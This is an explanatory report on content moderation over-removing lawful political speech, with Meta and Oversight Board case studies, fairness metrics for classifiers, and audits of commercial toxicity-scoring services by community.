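# Over-removal of non-hateful political speech by content moderation, and the evidence on which communities it affects

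## How lawful posts come to be removed

Social media companies use software and human reviewers to enforce rules on what people may post, and some of what they remove is lawful speech that attacks nobody. In early 2025 a Facebook user in Kenya dismissed a politician's announcement as meant for "tugeges", a word that many Kenyans use for voters who follow a leader blindly. Meta, which owns Facebook, had listed the word as a banned slur, so its software deleted the comment and recorded a penalty against the user. Meta restored the comment five months later, according to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*.

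The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through an irrevocable trust, reviews a selection of the company's moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to reply to the Board's policy recommendations.

Over-removal means taking down a post that breaks neither the law nor the platform's rules, or one that only an overbroad rule forbids. The Oversight Board calls this overenforcement in its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. Under-removal means leaving up a post that does break the rules. The Kenyan comment shows why the definition of over-removal has to cover overbroad rules. The fault was in Meta's list, which both the company's software and the moderator who rejected the user's appeal had followed.

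Automated removal is older than the current wave of AI. Jillian York and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, describe its history in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026). Platforms began with spam filters, keyword blacklists and tools that recognise copies of known child abuse images. In 2017, Facebook described its use of AI against extremist posts as "fairly recent". In 2020, the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators just as social media use jumped, and platforms shifted much more of the work to software. Platforms still use the older tools alongside the newer ones, and each makes different kinds of mistakes.

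### Lawful, allowed and non-hateful

Arguments about wrongful removal often confuse three standards: whether a post is lawful, whether the platform allows it, and whether it is hateful. National law decides whether a post is lawful, so the answer varies by country. The platform's rules, which Meta calls its Community Standards, decide whether a post is allowed, and they forbid much that the law permits. Whether a post is hateful depends on what it does, and Meta defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, over characteristics such as race, ethnicity or disability.

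Whether a post is lawful, whether it is hateful and whether it breaks a platform's rules are separate questions. A photograph of a bare female breast is lawful in most countries and is not hateful, but Meta generally forbids it outside educational and medical uses. A racial slur aimed at a stranger is hateful and Meta bans it, though the US Constitution usually protects it from government punishment. Criticism of a ruler may be a crime in one country without breaking any Meta rule. Meta can restrict access to such a post after a formal government report. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* describes a separate notice for users whose posts are restricted this way, so that they can tell a legal restriction from a breach of the Community Standards.

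A user who proves that a post was legal has not shown that the platform misapplied its rules, since those rules can forbid lawful speech. Nor does breaking the rules prove that a post was hateful. In 2024 Kenya's state-run National Cohesion and Integration Commission warned that "tugeges" was hurtful and dehumanising when aimed at political opponents, but left the word out of its lexicon of hate speech. The comment could be rude and lawful and still break Meta's rules.

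### From written rule to removal

Much of what outsiders know about how individual posts are moderated comes from Meta, because the Oversight Board questions the company about specific decisions and publishes its answers. Not every post goes through every stage of moderation, and the order varies.

Lawful posts can be removed because the written rule forbids more than its purpose requires. Meta explains in its policy on violent images that people need to share some graphic material to condemn atrocities. But the operative rule banned every video showing internal organs outside a medical setting, and reviewers could not put such a video behind a warning screen instead. The Oversight Board criticised this mismatch in *Al-Shifa Hospital*, its December 2023 decision about footage of the aftermath of a strike in Gaza. Meta tells reviewers to follow the letter of such bans, so even a careful reviewer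 would have wrongly removed the footage.

Platforms supplement their public rules with internal definitions, examples and lists. Under its dangerous organisations policy, Meta removes posts that glorify, support or represent groups and people on its list of dangerous entities. The Oversight Board found in 2025 that Meta's internal criteria for identifying hate groups' symbols were much broader than its public explanation, so a user could follow the published rule and still lose a post. Lists can also lead to removals when a lawful group is mistaken for a listed one. Meta took down two posts that shared a press release from the Oromo Liberation Front, a legal Ethiopian party, and later acknowledged that the party was distinct from a similarly named armed group on its list (Oversight Board, *Press Release by the Oromo Liberation Front*, 2026).

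Software called a classifier then scores the post for how likely it is to break a given rule. The classifier learns from posts that people have already judged, so it can absorb their mistakes and prejudices, and it learns little about dialects that those posts barely cover. It can also miss context that a person would see at once. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes a nudity classifier that removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image.

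The company decides what happens to a post with a given score. In the process that Meta (2022) describes, one model makes the prediction and a separate enforcement system deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer. The threshold is the score above which the platform removes the post or sends it to a reviewer. If a classifier gives a post 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the post stays up when the removal threshold is 0.8 and comes down when it is 0.6.

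After Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta faced a surge of violent material and lowered the thresholds of its graphic-violence classifier for posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. It did the same for classifiers that detect hate speech and incitement, according to the Oversight Board's summary of its first decisions on the war. With lower thresholds, the classifiers caught more violating posts but also removed more posts that broke no rules. When a threshold applies to only one region, people there can have posts wrongly removed that would stay up if posted elsewhere. Meta had not restored the graphic-violence thresholds by 11 December.

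A keyword blocklist is a cruder tool that triggers removal or review wherever a listed word appears. A hashtag blocklist hides or limits every post that carries a listed tag. Neither can distinguish an insult from a quotation of it or from a joke by the people it targets. The meanings of words also change. Meta listed "tugeges" in January 2024 because of how Kenyans had used it around the 2022 election, but by the time of the deleted comment many used it for gullible voters of any ethnicity. Meta audits its slur lists, but how often depends on the staff and regional expertise it assigns.

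Image matching finds copies of pictures and videos that the platform has already judged. The system converts the file into a string of data called a hash, stores the hash in a bank, and compares other files with it. Depending on the bank, a match can lead to deletion, a warning screen or nothing at all. Matching spares reviewers from judging the same picture thousands of times, but if the original judgement was wrong, the system repeats the error on every copy it finds. Matching can also go wrong when a small change alters the meaning. Meta gives the example of a screenshot of a false headline in which someone has changed two words and made the headline true. A system that treats near-copies as copies would delete the true version too.

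The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a wrongful removal. During protests over a police killing, a user posted a drawing of police officers beating a man, in the style of the national police crest. Sixteen months later, Meta's software deleted it because a reviewer had wrongly added the same image to a bank of images associated with criminal organisations. Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered that bank, but this did not prevent the error. Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board took up the case. Meta has since added a mechanism to detect sudden spikes in wrongful matches.

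Posts also reach moderators because other users report them. Reports bring in local knowledge that software lacks, but they also depend on who reads the posts, so a group with many hostile readers can expect more of them. A report is weak evidence of a violation. Meta says that when reviewers worked mostly on user reports, they often spent too much time on minor or "clearly non-violating" material. The company now ranks posts for human review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Software decides some reports without human involvement.

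Human reviewers take the cases that software cannot settle. Meta's *How review teams work* describes individual queues, routing by language and subject, and escalation to specialists. Its example of a hard case is a racial slur that one person uses as an insult and another uses about themselves with pride. Reviewers make mistakes when they don't know the dialect or the religious phrase, or when they see the post without the conversation around it. They may also have to remove a post they understand correctly, because they must apply the platform's guidance.

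People may review a smaller share of moderation decisions in future. In March 2026 Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced a phased move towards "AI-first enforcement", with systems covering the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. People will still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. Meta says the new systems handle slang and cultural nuance better than the old ones, and that it will deploy each system only after it consistently outperforms existing methods in tests.

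### Strikes and appeals

When a platform removes a post, it often also records a penalty, called a strike, against the account. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, whether a removal leads to a strike depends on the severity and context of the post, and strikes expire after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning. On Facebook, two to six strikes lead to restrictions on particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from creating any content for a day, and the tenth for 30 days, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*. Breaches of the more severe policies, such as the dangerous organisations policy, can bring extra restrictions from the first strike. Instagram does not have this series of suspensions, but users with strikes there can lose access to live video and be excluded from recommendations. On both platforms, users with enough strikes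 lose their accounts.

Because strikes add up, repeated moderation errors can leave a user unable to post even though they have broken no rule. A user whose vocabulary or subject keeps triggering the same faulty classifier collects strikes faster than someone who posts about football. Since early 2025, Meta has let first-time offenders clear a strike by completing a short educational exercise. The option excludes the most severe categories, including support for dangerous organisations, so a person whom Meta mistakes for a supporter of a listed group cannot use it. A user who completes the exercise instead of appealing clears the strike without getting the removal reviewed.

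Appeals are meant to correct mistaken removals. If an appeal succeeds, Meta restores the post and cancels the strike, but an appeal can also repeat the original error. In the Al-Shifa case, Meta's software removed the video and then automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers were highly confident that the video broke the rules. Human reviewers can also make mistakes. In the Colombian case, Meta rejected the appeal after finding that the cartoon broke a different rule, and later conceded that both decisions were wrong. Users can now attach an explanation, for instance that a post was satire, which gives reviewers some context. The last resort is the Oversight Board, which takes up only selected cases.

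### Bias, cultural misreading and policy wording

In *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?* (2025), Lisa Macpherson, policy director at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, gives three possible reasons why marginalised communities might lose more posts than others: bias in algorithms and training data, systems that miss cultural context, and the way companies write their policies.

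Bias means that a platform treats groups differently, by intent or in effect. An executive who orders staff to suppress one party's posts is biased by intent. Bias can also be unintentional, when a rule or system that looks neutral affects groups differently. For example, a classifier may have learned from labels that treat one group's ordinary speech as aggressive. Cultural misreading means that the reviewer or the software misunderstands dialect, religion or context, for example by taking a prayer for a threat. Policy wording is the cause when reviewers understand the post and apply the rule as written, but the rule is too broad.

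One way to distinguish the causes of removal is to ask what would have kept the post up. If an identical post from another group would have stayed up, the cause is bias. If a reviewer fluent in the dialect would have left it up, the cause is misreading. If even that reviewer would have had to delete it, the cause is the wording of the rule. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, hiring more Arabic speakers does not help if a rule requires them to delete harmless Arabic posts.

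The explanations also overlap. A ban on a word that mostly one religious community uses is a fault in the rule's wording, and its effect is biased even if every reviewer applies it evenly. In Kenya the moderator applied the list correctly, which suggests the fault was in the wording, but the word was on the list because Meta had misjudged what the word had come to mean. We therefore can't infer the cause from a difference in removals between two groups, and the difference remains even if its cause is innocent.

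### The price of removing less

If a platform keeps the same classifier but requires more confidence before removing a post, it will remove fewer innocent posts and leave more harmful ones up. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged this tradeoff in January 2025 when he announced that the company would require much higher confidence before its filters took content down. "It means we're going to catch less bad stuff," Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, though he said fewer innocent people would lose posts and accounts.

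Leaving abusive posts up also harms people, and can silence them as effectively as deleting their own posts. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the images only after she complained to employees she knew. She told the Board that the harassment had forced her to take security measures that restricted her personal and professional life.

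However, a better classifier, a more current word list or a reviewer who knows the language can reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations, and a platform with poor tools can make both errors at once. Ahead of elections in the United States and Brazil, the Oversight Board (2026) said in October that Meta's failures at such times often include both, with wrongful removals suppressing political speech and missed violations undermining the vote.

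## Measuring wrongful removal and comparing communities

A rule-abiding post that a platform flags or removes is a false positive. A count of false positives means little until we divide it by something, and the choice of divisor can reverse a comparison between two communities. Four measures recur in the evidence:

False positive rate = wrongly removed posts ÷ all rule-abiding posts

Precision = rightly removed posts ÷ all removed posts

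Recall = rightly removed posts ÷ all posts that break the rules

Wrongful removals per user = wrongly removed posts ÷ users

A false positive rate of 0.1% means that one rule-abiding post in a thousand comes down. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, so at 90% precision, one removal in ten was a mistake. Recall measures under-removal. A system with 80% recall leaves up a fifth of the violations. Wrongful removals per user come closest to what people experience, because strikes attach to accounts. But people who post a lot will have more posts wrongly removed, even if the platform treats every post alike.

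### How precision and the false positive rate are linked

Suppose a community writes N posts and a share p of them break the rules. The platform catches a share T of the violations, so it rightly removes N × T × p posts. If its false positive rate is F, it also wrongly removes N × F × (1 − p) posts. Dividing the wrongful removals by all removals makes N cancel out:

Wrongful share of removals = F(1 − p) / (F(1 − p) + Tp)

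Precision is one minus the share of removals that are mistaken. Because most posts are not hateful, even a very low false positive rate can make that share large. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated that 0.29% of tweets posted on one day in September 2022 were hateful. At that rate, if a system caught 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly removed one in a thousand of the others, 30% of its removals would be mistaken.

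Now take two imaginary communities under the same platform. Each writes a million posts, and the system catches 80% of violations in both.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 10,000 (1%) | 2,000 (0.2%) |
| Rightly removed | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Rule-abiding posts | 990,000 | 998,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Wrongly removed | 2,970 | 998 |
| Precision | 72.9% | 61.6% |

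Precision is higher for A than for B, even though the platform removes A's innocent posts three times as often as B's. A has five times as many violations as B, so correct removals make up a larger share of its removals. A company that published only precision for each community would make B look worse treated.

Counting wrongful removals per user can change the comparison again. If A has 100,000 users and B has 20,000 who each post five times as much, A has about three wrongful removals per 100 users and B has about five. Differences in how much each user posts could also affect the per-user comparison of Arabic and Hebrew posts inside Meta, which a later section covers.

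Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is worse than any of these measures. The European Union's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) showed in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a poor filter can score highly on this measure. They ran a simple keyword filter over 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which human labellers had marked as toxic. The filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments, but one that removed nothing would have been right about 94%. The keyword filter missed two-thirds of the toxic comments, and 42% of what it removed was not toxic.

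### Why fairness criteria conflict

Anyone who wants a platform to treat communities A and B equally has to specify which measure should be equal. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds, which requires the same false positive rate and the same recall in every group. An alternative is equal precision, which requires that a removal be equally likely to be justified whichever group the post's author belongs to. When the groups violate the rules at different rates, a platform generally cannot satisfy both criteria.

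Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the constraint while studying software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In the symbols used here, it is

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × T

By the earlier formula, if communities A and B both had 72.9% precision and 80% recall, B's false positive rate would have to be 0.06%, a fifth of A's. If both had a false positive rate of 0.1% at the same recall, A's precision would be 89% and B's would stay at 61.6%. The platform could equalise both precision and the false positive rate only if recall differed, for example if it caught 80% of the violations in B and 16% in A. That would leave far more abuse up in A.

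Chouldechova's example was a dispute over a risk score called COMPAS. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings held because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

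Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had already proved a related result about scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions. Scores should mean the same thing in each group, so that 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are positive. The average score of negative cases should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of positive cases. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rate of positive cases. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

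A gap in false positive rates is therefore weak evidence of biased software. Suppose a classifier correctly gives a 90% chance of breaking the rules to 1,000 of community C's 10,000 posts and 100 of community D's 10,000 posts, and correctly clears the rest. If the platform removes every post with that score, it wrongly removes 100 posts from C and 10 from D. The false positive rates are 1.1% and 0.1%, although the software treated equally risky posts identically. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. They prefer to treat similarly risky cases similarly and accept that error rates will then differ.

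Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook reached much the same view about moderation in *Fairness On The Ground* (2021). If a missed violation does c times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the platform does least harm by removing posts whose probability of violating exceeds 1/(1 + c). When a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed violation, c is 0.1 and the cut-off is 91%. The team would apply the same cut-off to every group unless someone openly decides that mistakes harm one group more. Equalizing false positive rates would usually mean more lenient treatment for whichever group posts more bullying.

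They also object that easy cases distort the false positive rate. A post such as "Happy birthday!" is very unlikely to be removed, but it still adds a rule-abiding post to the denominator. A community could halve its false positive rate by posting enough small talk to double its total of rule-abiding posts, even if its political posts were removed as often as before. A better comparison would count only posts on the same subject, such as a war or an election.

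Despite these objections, innocent members of C still lose posts eleven times as often as those of D. Kleinberg and colleagues write that such people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". A difference in false positive rates still measures who bears the mistakes, even when it doesn't reveal the cause. The same-cut-off approach also depends on correct labels, because the Facebook team checks it by measuring what share of posts scoring near the threshold really broke the rules.

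### What counts as a correct removal

Before a removal can be counted as wrong, someone must decide whether the post should have stayed up. Researchers call the labels they treat as correct the "ground truth", and every figure above depends on these labels.

Labellers need a standard for judging removals. It could be the law or the platform's own rules, since Wei and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act covers both illegal posts and posts that break a platform's terms. Checking against the law means turning statutes into instructions that people without legal training can follow. Checking against platform rules is easier and fits what platforms mostly do. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. But this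 standard misses over-removal caused by an overbroad rule. A labeller who checked the Kenyan "tugeges" comment against Meta's slur list would have marked the removal as correct. Meta's own estimates miss such cases too, because its *Precision* (2025) defines a correct removal by Meta's policies.

People also disagree about what a rule covers. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets and found only moderate agreement at the boundary between hate and other speech. Researchers then have to decide how much agreement makes a post hateful, and that decision affects the results. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, used sentences scored by how much annotators agreed that each was offensive. When the researchers lowered the score at which a sentence counted as hateful, the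 hateful set included more ambiguous sentences, and the filter's measured recall fell even though the filter had not changed.

An audit can mistake a correct moderation decision for an error when its annotators lack context. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) re-examined 50 posts that carried a warning label on the social network Bluesky but that most of its annotators had judged safe. Some were replies that the annotators had read without the post they answered, so they could not judge the tone. Counting these as Bluesky's mistakes would overstate its false positives.

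In the same audit, Bluesky had labelled six of 1,000 random posts, and annotators agreed that all six were unsafe. That is 100% precision, but six labels establish little about the system's true precision. A system with a true precision of 61% would get all six right about one time in twenty.

Labels can also contain the errors a study is trying to measure. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 experiment in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. It also covers research in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If similar people label both the posts that train a classifier and the posts that test it, the mistakes the classifier learns from those labels are scored as correct.

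The effect can be large enough to hide a real gap between communities. Suppose labellers make the same mistakes as the software about community A's posts, and mark 2,000 of its 2,970 wrongful removals as genuine violations. A's measured precision rises from 72.9% to 91.2%, and its measured false positive rate drops to just under 0.1%, the same as B's, even though 2,970 of its innocent posts were still removed.

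Company audits have this weakness too. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, warns that software, appeal reviewers and auditors may all misapply a policy in the same way. The audit then overstates precision, and few appeals succeed because the reviewers repeat the mistake.

### Why removal counts, appeals and complaints fall short

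Most public evidence about wrongful removal consists of counts, and the usual counts don't give a false positive rate. Wei and colleagues observe that a rise in hate speech removals may reflect more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy. Comparisons between communities have the same problem. If communities A and B both had a false positive rate of 0.1%, A would still have 8,990 posts removed and B 2,598, because A has more violations.

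An estimate of wrongful removals alone is better but still lacks a denominator. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company's count of wrongful removals rises when it removes more content overall, even if the proportion that are wrongful stays the same.

Appeal data also depend on who chooses to appeal. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed internally after the Digital Services Act took effect. Users who appeal are not a random sample, so this does not mean that 30% of removals were wrong. If A's users appeal 300 wrongful removals and 700 justified ones, while B's appeal 300 wrongful and 100 justified, perfect reviewers would reverse 30% of the appealed removals in A and 75% in B. B would seem to be treated far worse, though its false positive rate is a third of A's.

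Successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Agarwal and colleagues show that if a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals on the original evidence, it has conceded that at least 4.7% were wrong. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have missed its target, unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves mistakes or favours. The true number of wrongful removals could be much higher, since many users never appeal. Agarwal and colleagues also state that their method cannot detect discrimination, and that it gives less protection to groups that appeal less.

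Successful appeals do not give even a minimum count of wrongful removals if users win for reasons unrelated to their posts. Under the Digital Services Act, users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, and platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith. Courthouse News notes that platforms that repeatedly refuse to provide evidence could attract scrutiny from regulators. If such a body ruled for a user only because the platform had sent no evidence, the ruling would show only that the platform did not defend its decision, not that the decision was wrong.

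Complaints collected by advocacy groups are even less suitable for estimating the rate of wrongful removal. A group hears from people who know it exists, trust it and believe that the platform wronged them. It cannot count the users who lost posts and didn't complain, or the legitimate posts that stayed up. Complaints can establish that a type of mistake happens and describe it in detail, but if a group receives a hundred from one community and ten from another, the difference may only reflect where it advertised.

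A researcher outside the company could measure the false positive rate by recording posts soon after publication, labelling them, and checking later which ones the platform had removed. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value would take about 96,000 labelled posts, according to the formula that Wei and colleagues use for rare events, and comparing communities would take that many from each.

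The platform can estimate a community's false positive rate more easily. It can label a sample of the posts it removed, estimate how many of the community's posts were wrongly removed, and divide by the number of posts the community wrote. The result is almost exactly the false positive rate because nearly all posts are innocent. For community B, it is 998 in a million. But platforms often don't know which community a user belongs to. Bakalar and colleagues write that internet companies rarely collect or infer race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, and that missing data had prevented some of Facebook's own fairness analyses. Language is easier to record, but it is a poor indicator of nationality or politics.

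### Separating bias, misreading and wording

Researchers cannot identify the cause of moderation errors from error rates alone, even if the rates are perfectly accurate. Hardt and colleagues proved that different causes can produce identical statistics on decisions, correct answers and group membership. To distinguish the effects of biased software, cultural misreading and overbroad rules, researchers have to run experiments or examine the posts themselves.

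Researchers use matched posts to test moderation software for bias. They write a sentence, change only the word that marks a group, such as "Muslim" to "Christian", and compare the scores. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of abuse-detection research, describes Counterfactual Token Fairness, a measure based on such swaps. Because the rest of the sentence is the same, any difference in scores must come from the changed word. A user loses a post because of that difference only if it pushes the score over the removal threshold. A swap can also change the meaning, since a slur that a group has reclaimed means something different when an outsider uses it. Invented sentences also can't show how often real users write anything similar.

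Human reviewers may be harsher towards one group, or they may simply be unable to tell its good posts from its bad ones. Bakalar and colleagues distinguish these with signal detection theory, a model from psychology. In the model, each post gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is. Impressions of innocent and violating posts form two overlapping bell curves, and the reviewer removes whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. The reviewer's false positive rate and miss rate (the share of violations left up) are enough to calculate both the cut-off and the distance between the curves:

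Cut-off = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

Distance = cut-off − Φ⁻¹(miss rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 5% of one group's innocent posts and miss 20% of its violations. The cut-off is 1.64 and the distance is 2.49. For a second group, with rates of 16% and 7%, the distance is almost the same but the cut-off is 0.99. If both groups break the rules equally often, the reviewers understand them equally well but are stricter with the second. If both rates are 20%, the distance is only 1.68, which is consistent with reviewers misreading the group's posts. The posts could also be hard for anyone to judge, or reviewers who care little about the group could be rushing through them, so a short distance does not rule out bias.

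A more direct test for misreading is to have people who know the dialect label the posts again. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, used a method that an audit of removals could adapt. For each of three dialects, three native speakers labelled every comment, using guidelines with examples from that dialect, and marked any comment that was not in it. An audit could give labellers a mix of removed posts and posts that stayed up, without revealing which were which, and show them the conversation around each post. It would also need a second group of labellers who don't know the dialect but have the same instructions and time. Otherwise, fluent labellers might clear more posts only because they worked more slowly than the platform's reviewers.

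Knowing a community does not always make labellers more lenient. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated posts about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did. Members of a group also disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that a simple contrast between insiders and outsiders misses these disagreements. With only three labellers per dialect, one person's vote can decide a post's label, so an audit should report how the votes split as well as the majority.

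Testing whether a rule's wording causes wrongful removals requires an expert who applies the rule exactly as written. Bakalar and colleagues separate the fairness of a policy from the fairness of its implementation, and use a policy expert's decision as the standard for judging ordinary reviewers. If the expert upholds the removal of a post that attacks nobody, the fault is in the rule. The expert has to understand the dialect used in the post, or misreadings will affect the test. The expert also needs the platform's internal definitions and lists.

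A check for wrongful removal should test the post against the rule that the platform cited. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* counts action under the wrong policy as an error. A spam post that Meta removed as support for terrorism did break a rule, so the removal may not count as a false positive, but the author can face a much heavier penalty than they would for spam.

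An auditor could run all these tests on one sample. Suppose a platform has removed 300 harmless posts from one community, and an expert who reads the dialect finds that the rule as written forbids 180 of them. Hiring more reviewers who speak the dialect would not keep those 180 up. If human reviewers removed another 90, and fluent labellers find that those posts break no rule, better language skills would help. Software removed the last 30, but it scores matched versions of those posts without the group's name below the removal threshold, which points to bias. Real samples will rarely divide this neatly, because a classifier trained on posts that people misread will also learn to react to the group's name.

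## Controlled tests of moderation software

In a controlled test, researchers choose the posts that moderation software will classify. They can calculate its false positive rate from the posts they label as harmless, without help from a platform.

Researchers test moderation software on real comments that people have already labelled, or on matched posts in which only the name of the group changes, often built from a template such as "I have a gay friend". Real comments resemble what users write, but comments about one group may be harder to judge than comments about another, a difference that matched posts remove.

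Most platforms give outsiders no way to run controlled tests of their moderation software. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, the audit of Twitch's chat filter, considered the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts. The audit needed adjustable machine-learning filters and somewhere to send hateful messages without exposing anyone to them. Only Reddit and Twitch looked suitable, and Reddit relied on outside plug-ins for machine learning.

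Other researchers therefore test moderation services that technology companies offer to websites. The website sends a comment, gets back a score and decides what to do with the comment. One of the most widely used services has been Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw built to score comments for toxicity. Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech and includes rudeness. Perspective's users have included The New York Times and Vox Media, and in 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Lost in Moderation* by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025).

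### How biased labels become biased predictions

Early studies, from 2018 to 2021, tested software that companies have since updated or replaced, but researchers still look for the errors those studies identified. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw (2018) found that a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". People online often used the word as an insult, so the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity in itself.

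HateXplain is a collection of short social media posts that researchers use to train and test classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of its posts containing neutral words for minority groups carried a hate speech label. Suppose a basic classifier learns from a collection with that proportion, in which half of all posts are hateful. Each of these words would multiply the classifier's estimated odds of hate by 85/15, or about 5.7. Adding one neutral word for a minority group would therefore raise a sentence's estimated chance of being hateful from 15% to 50%.

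In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, correlated with labels marking text as offensive in widely used training data, and that classifiers reproduced the pattern. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers from all five collections flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in standard American English.

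A classifier can wrongly flag harmless comments containing the word "gay" even if every label in its training data is right, because the word appears in many abusive comments. Adding harmless comments that contain the word to the training data can correct this. With dialect, the labels themselves may be wrong. If labellers call 10% of harmless posts in one dialect offensive, but only 2% in another, a classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will have false positive rates of 10% and 2%. Collecting more labels from the same people would not correct this error.

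Training data can also be too narrow. Hartmann and colleagues note that in one early collection of hateful tweets, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on such data may learn one person's habits instead of what makes a tweet sexist or racist.

HateCheck, a set of test sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, made it easier to identify which kinds of sentences moderation software misclassifies. It includes reclaimed slurs, negated insults and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech and often quote it). Perspective made fewer errors on HateCheck than the research models, but it still performed poorly on all three.

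Also in 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues used Perspective to compare tweets by American drag queens with tweets by white nationalists. Many of the drag queens' accounts got higher toxicity scores. Drag queens often trade mock insults, whereas a white nationalist can argue for racial separation in polite language, so the comparison suggests that the score depended more on vocabulary than on hostility. Because the study compared average scores rather than error rates, it doesn't show how many harmless tweets a platform would have removed.

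### Error rates by service and by group

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They sent about five million queries drawn from four collections of English text, each half hateful and half not. Civil Comments contains longer comments, while HateXplain contains short posts with explicit language. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen contains machine-written sentences, and its hateful half mostly avoids slurs. The table gives the false positive rate of each service on each collection.

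| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

Perspective's error rate depends on the dataset, with 1.2% of harmless texts wrongly flagged in ToxiGen and 42.3% in HateXplain. Error rates on HateXplain are high partly because its harmless posts also contain swearing and slurs. On ToxiGen, Perspective also missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences, so its low rate of wrongful flags there is not strong evidence of accuracy.

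Errors also depended on which group the speech was about. All five services tended to flag too much harmless speech about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jews, although 200 of the 400 were harmless.

The harmless sentences about some groups may have been harder to judge, which could explain these differences. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues swapped words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority, such as "gay" with "straight", in about 25,700 template sentences and 9,200 posts from HateXplain. "Gay" and related words raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Amazon's service had the strongest bias, which was against Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI's had the least bias overall. The effects for women and Black people were fairly small, and most services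 gave words for Latino people lower scores than words for white people.

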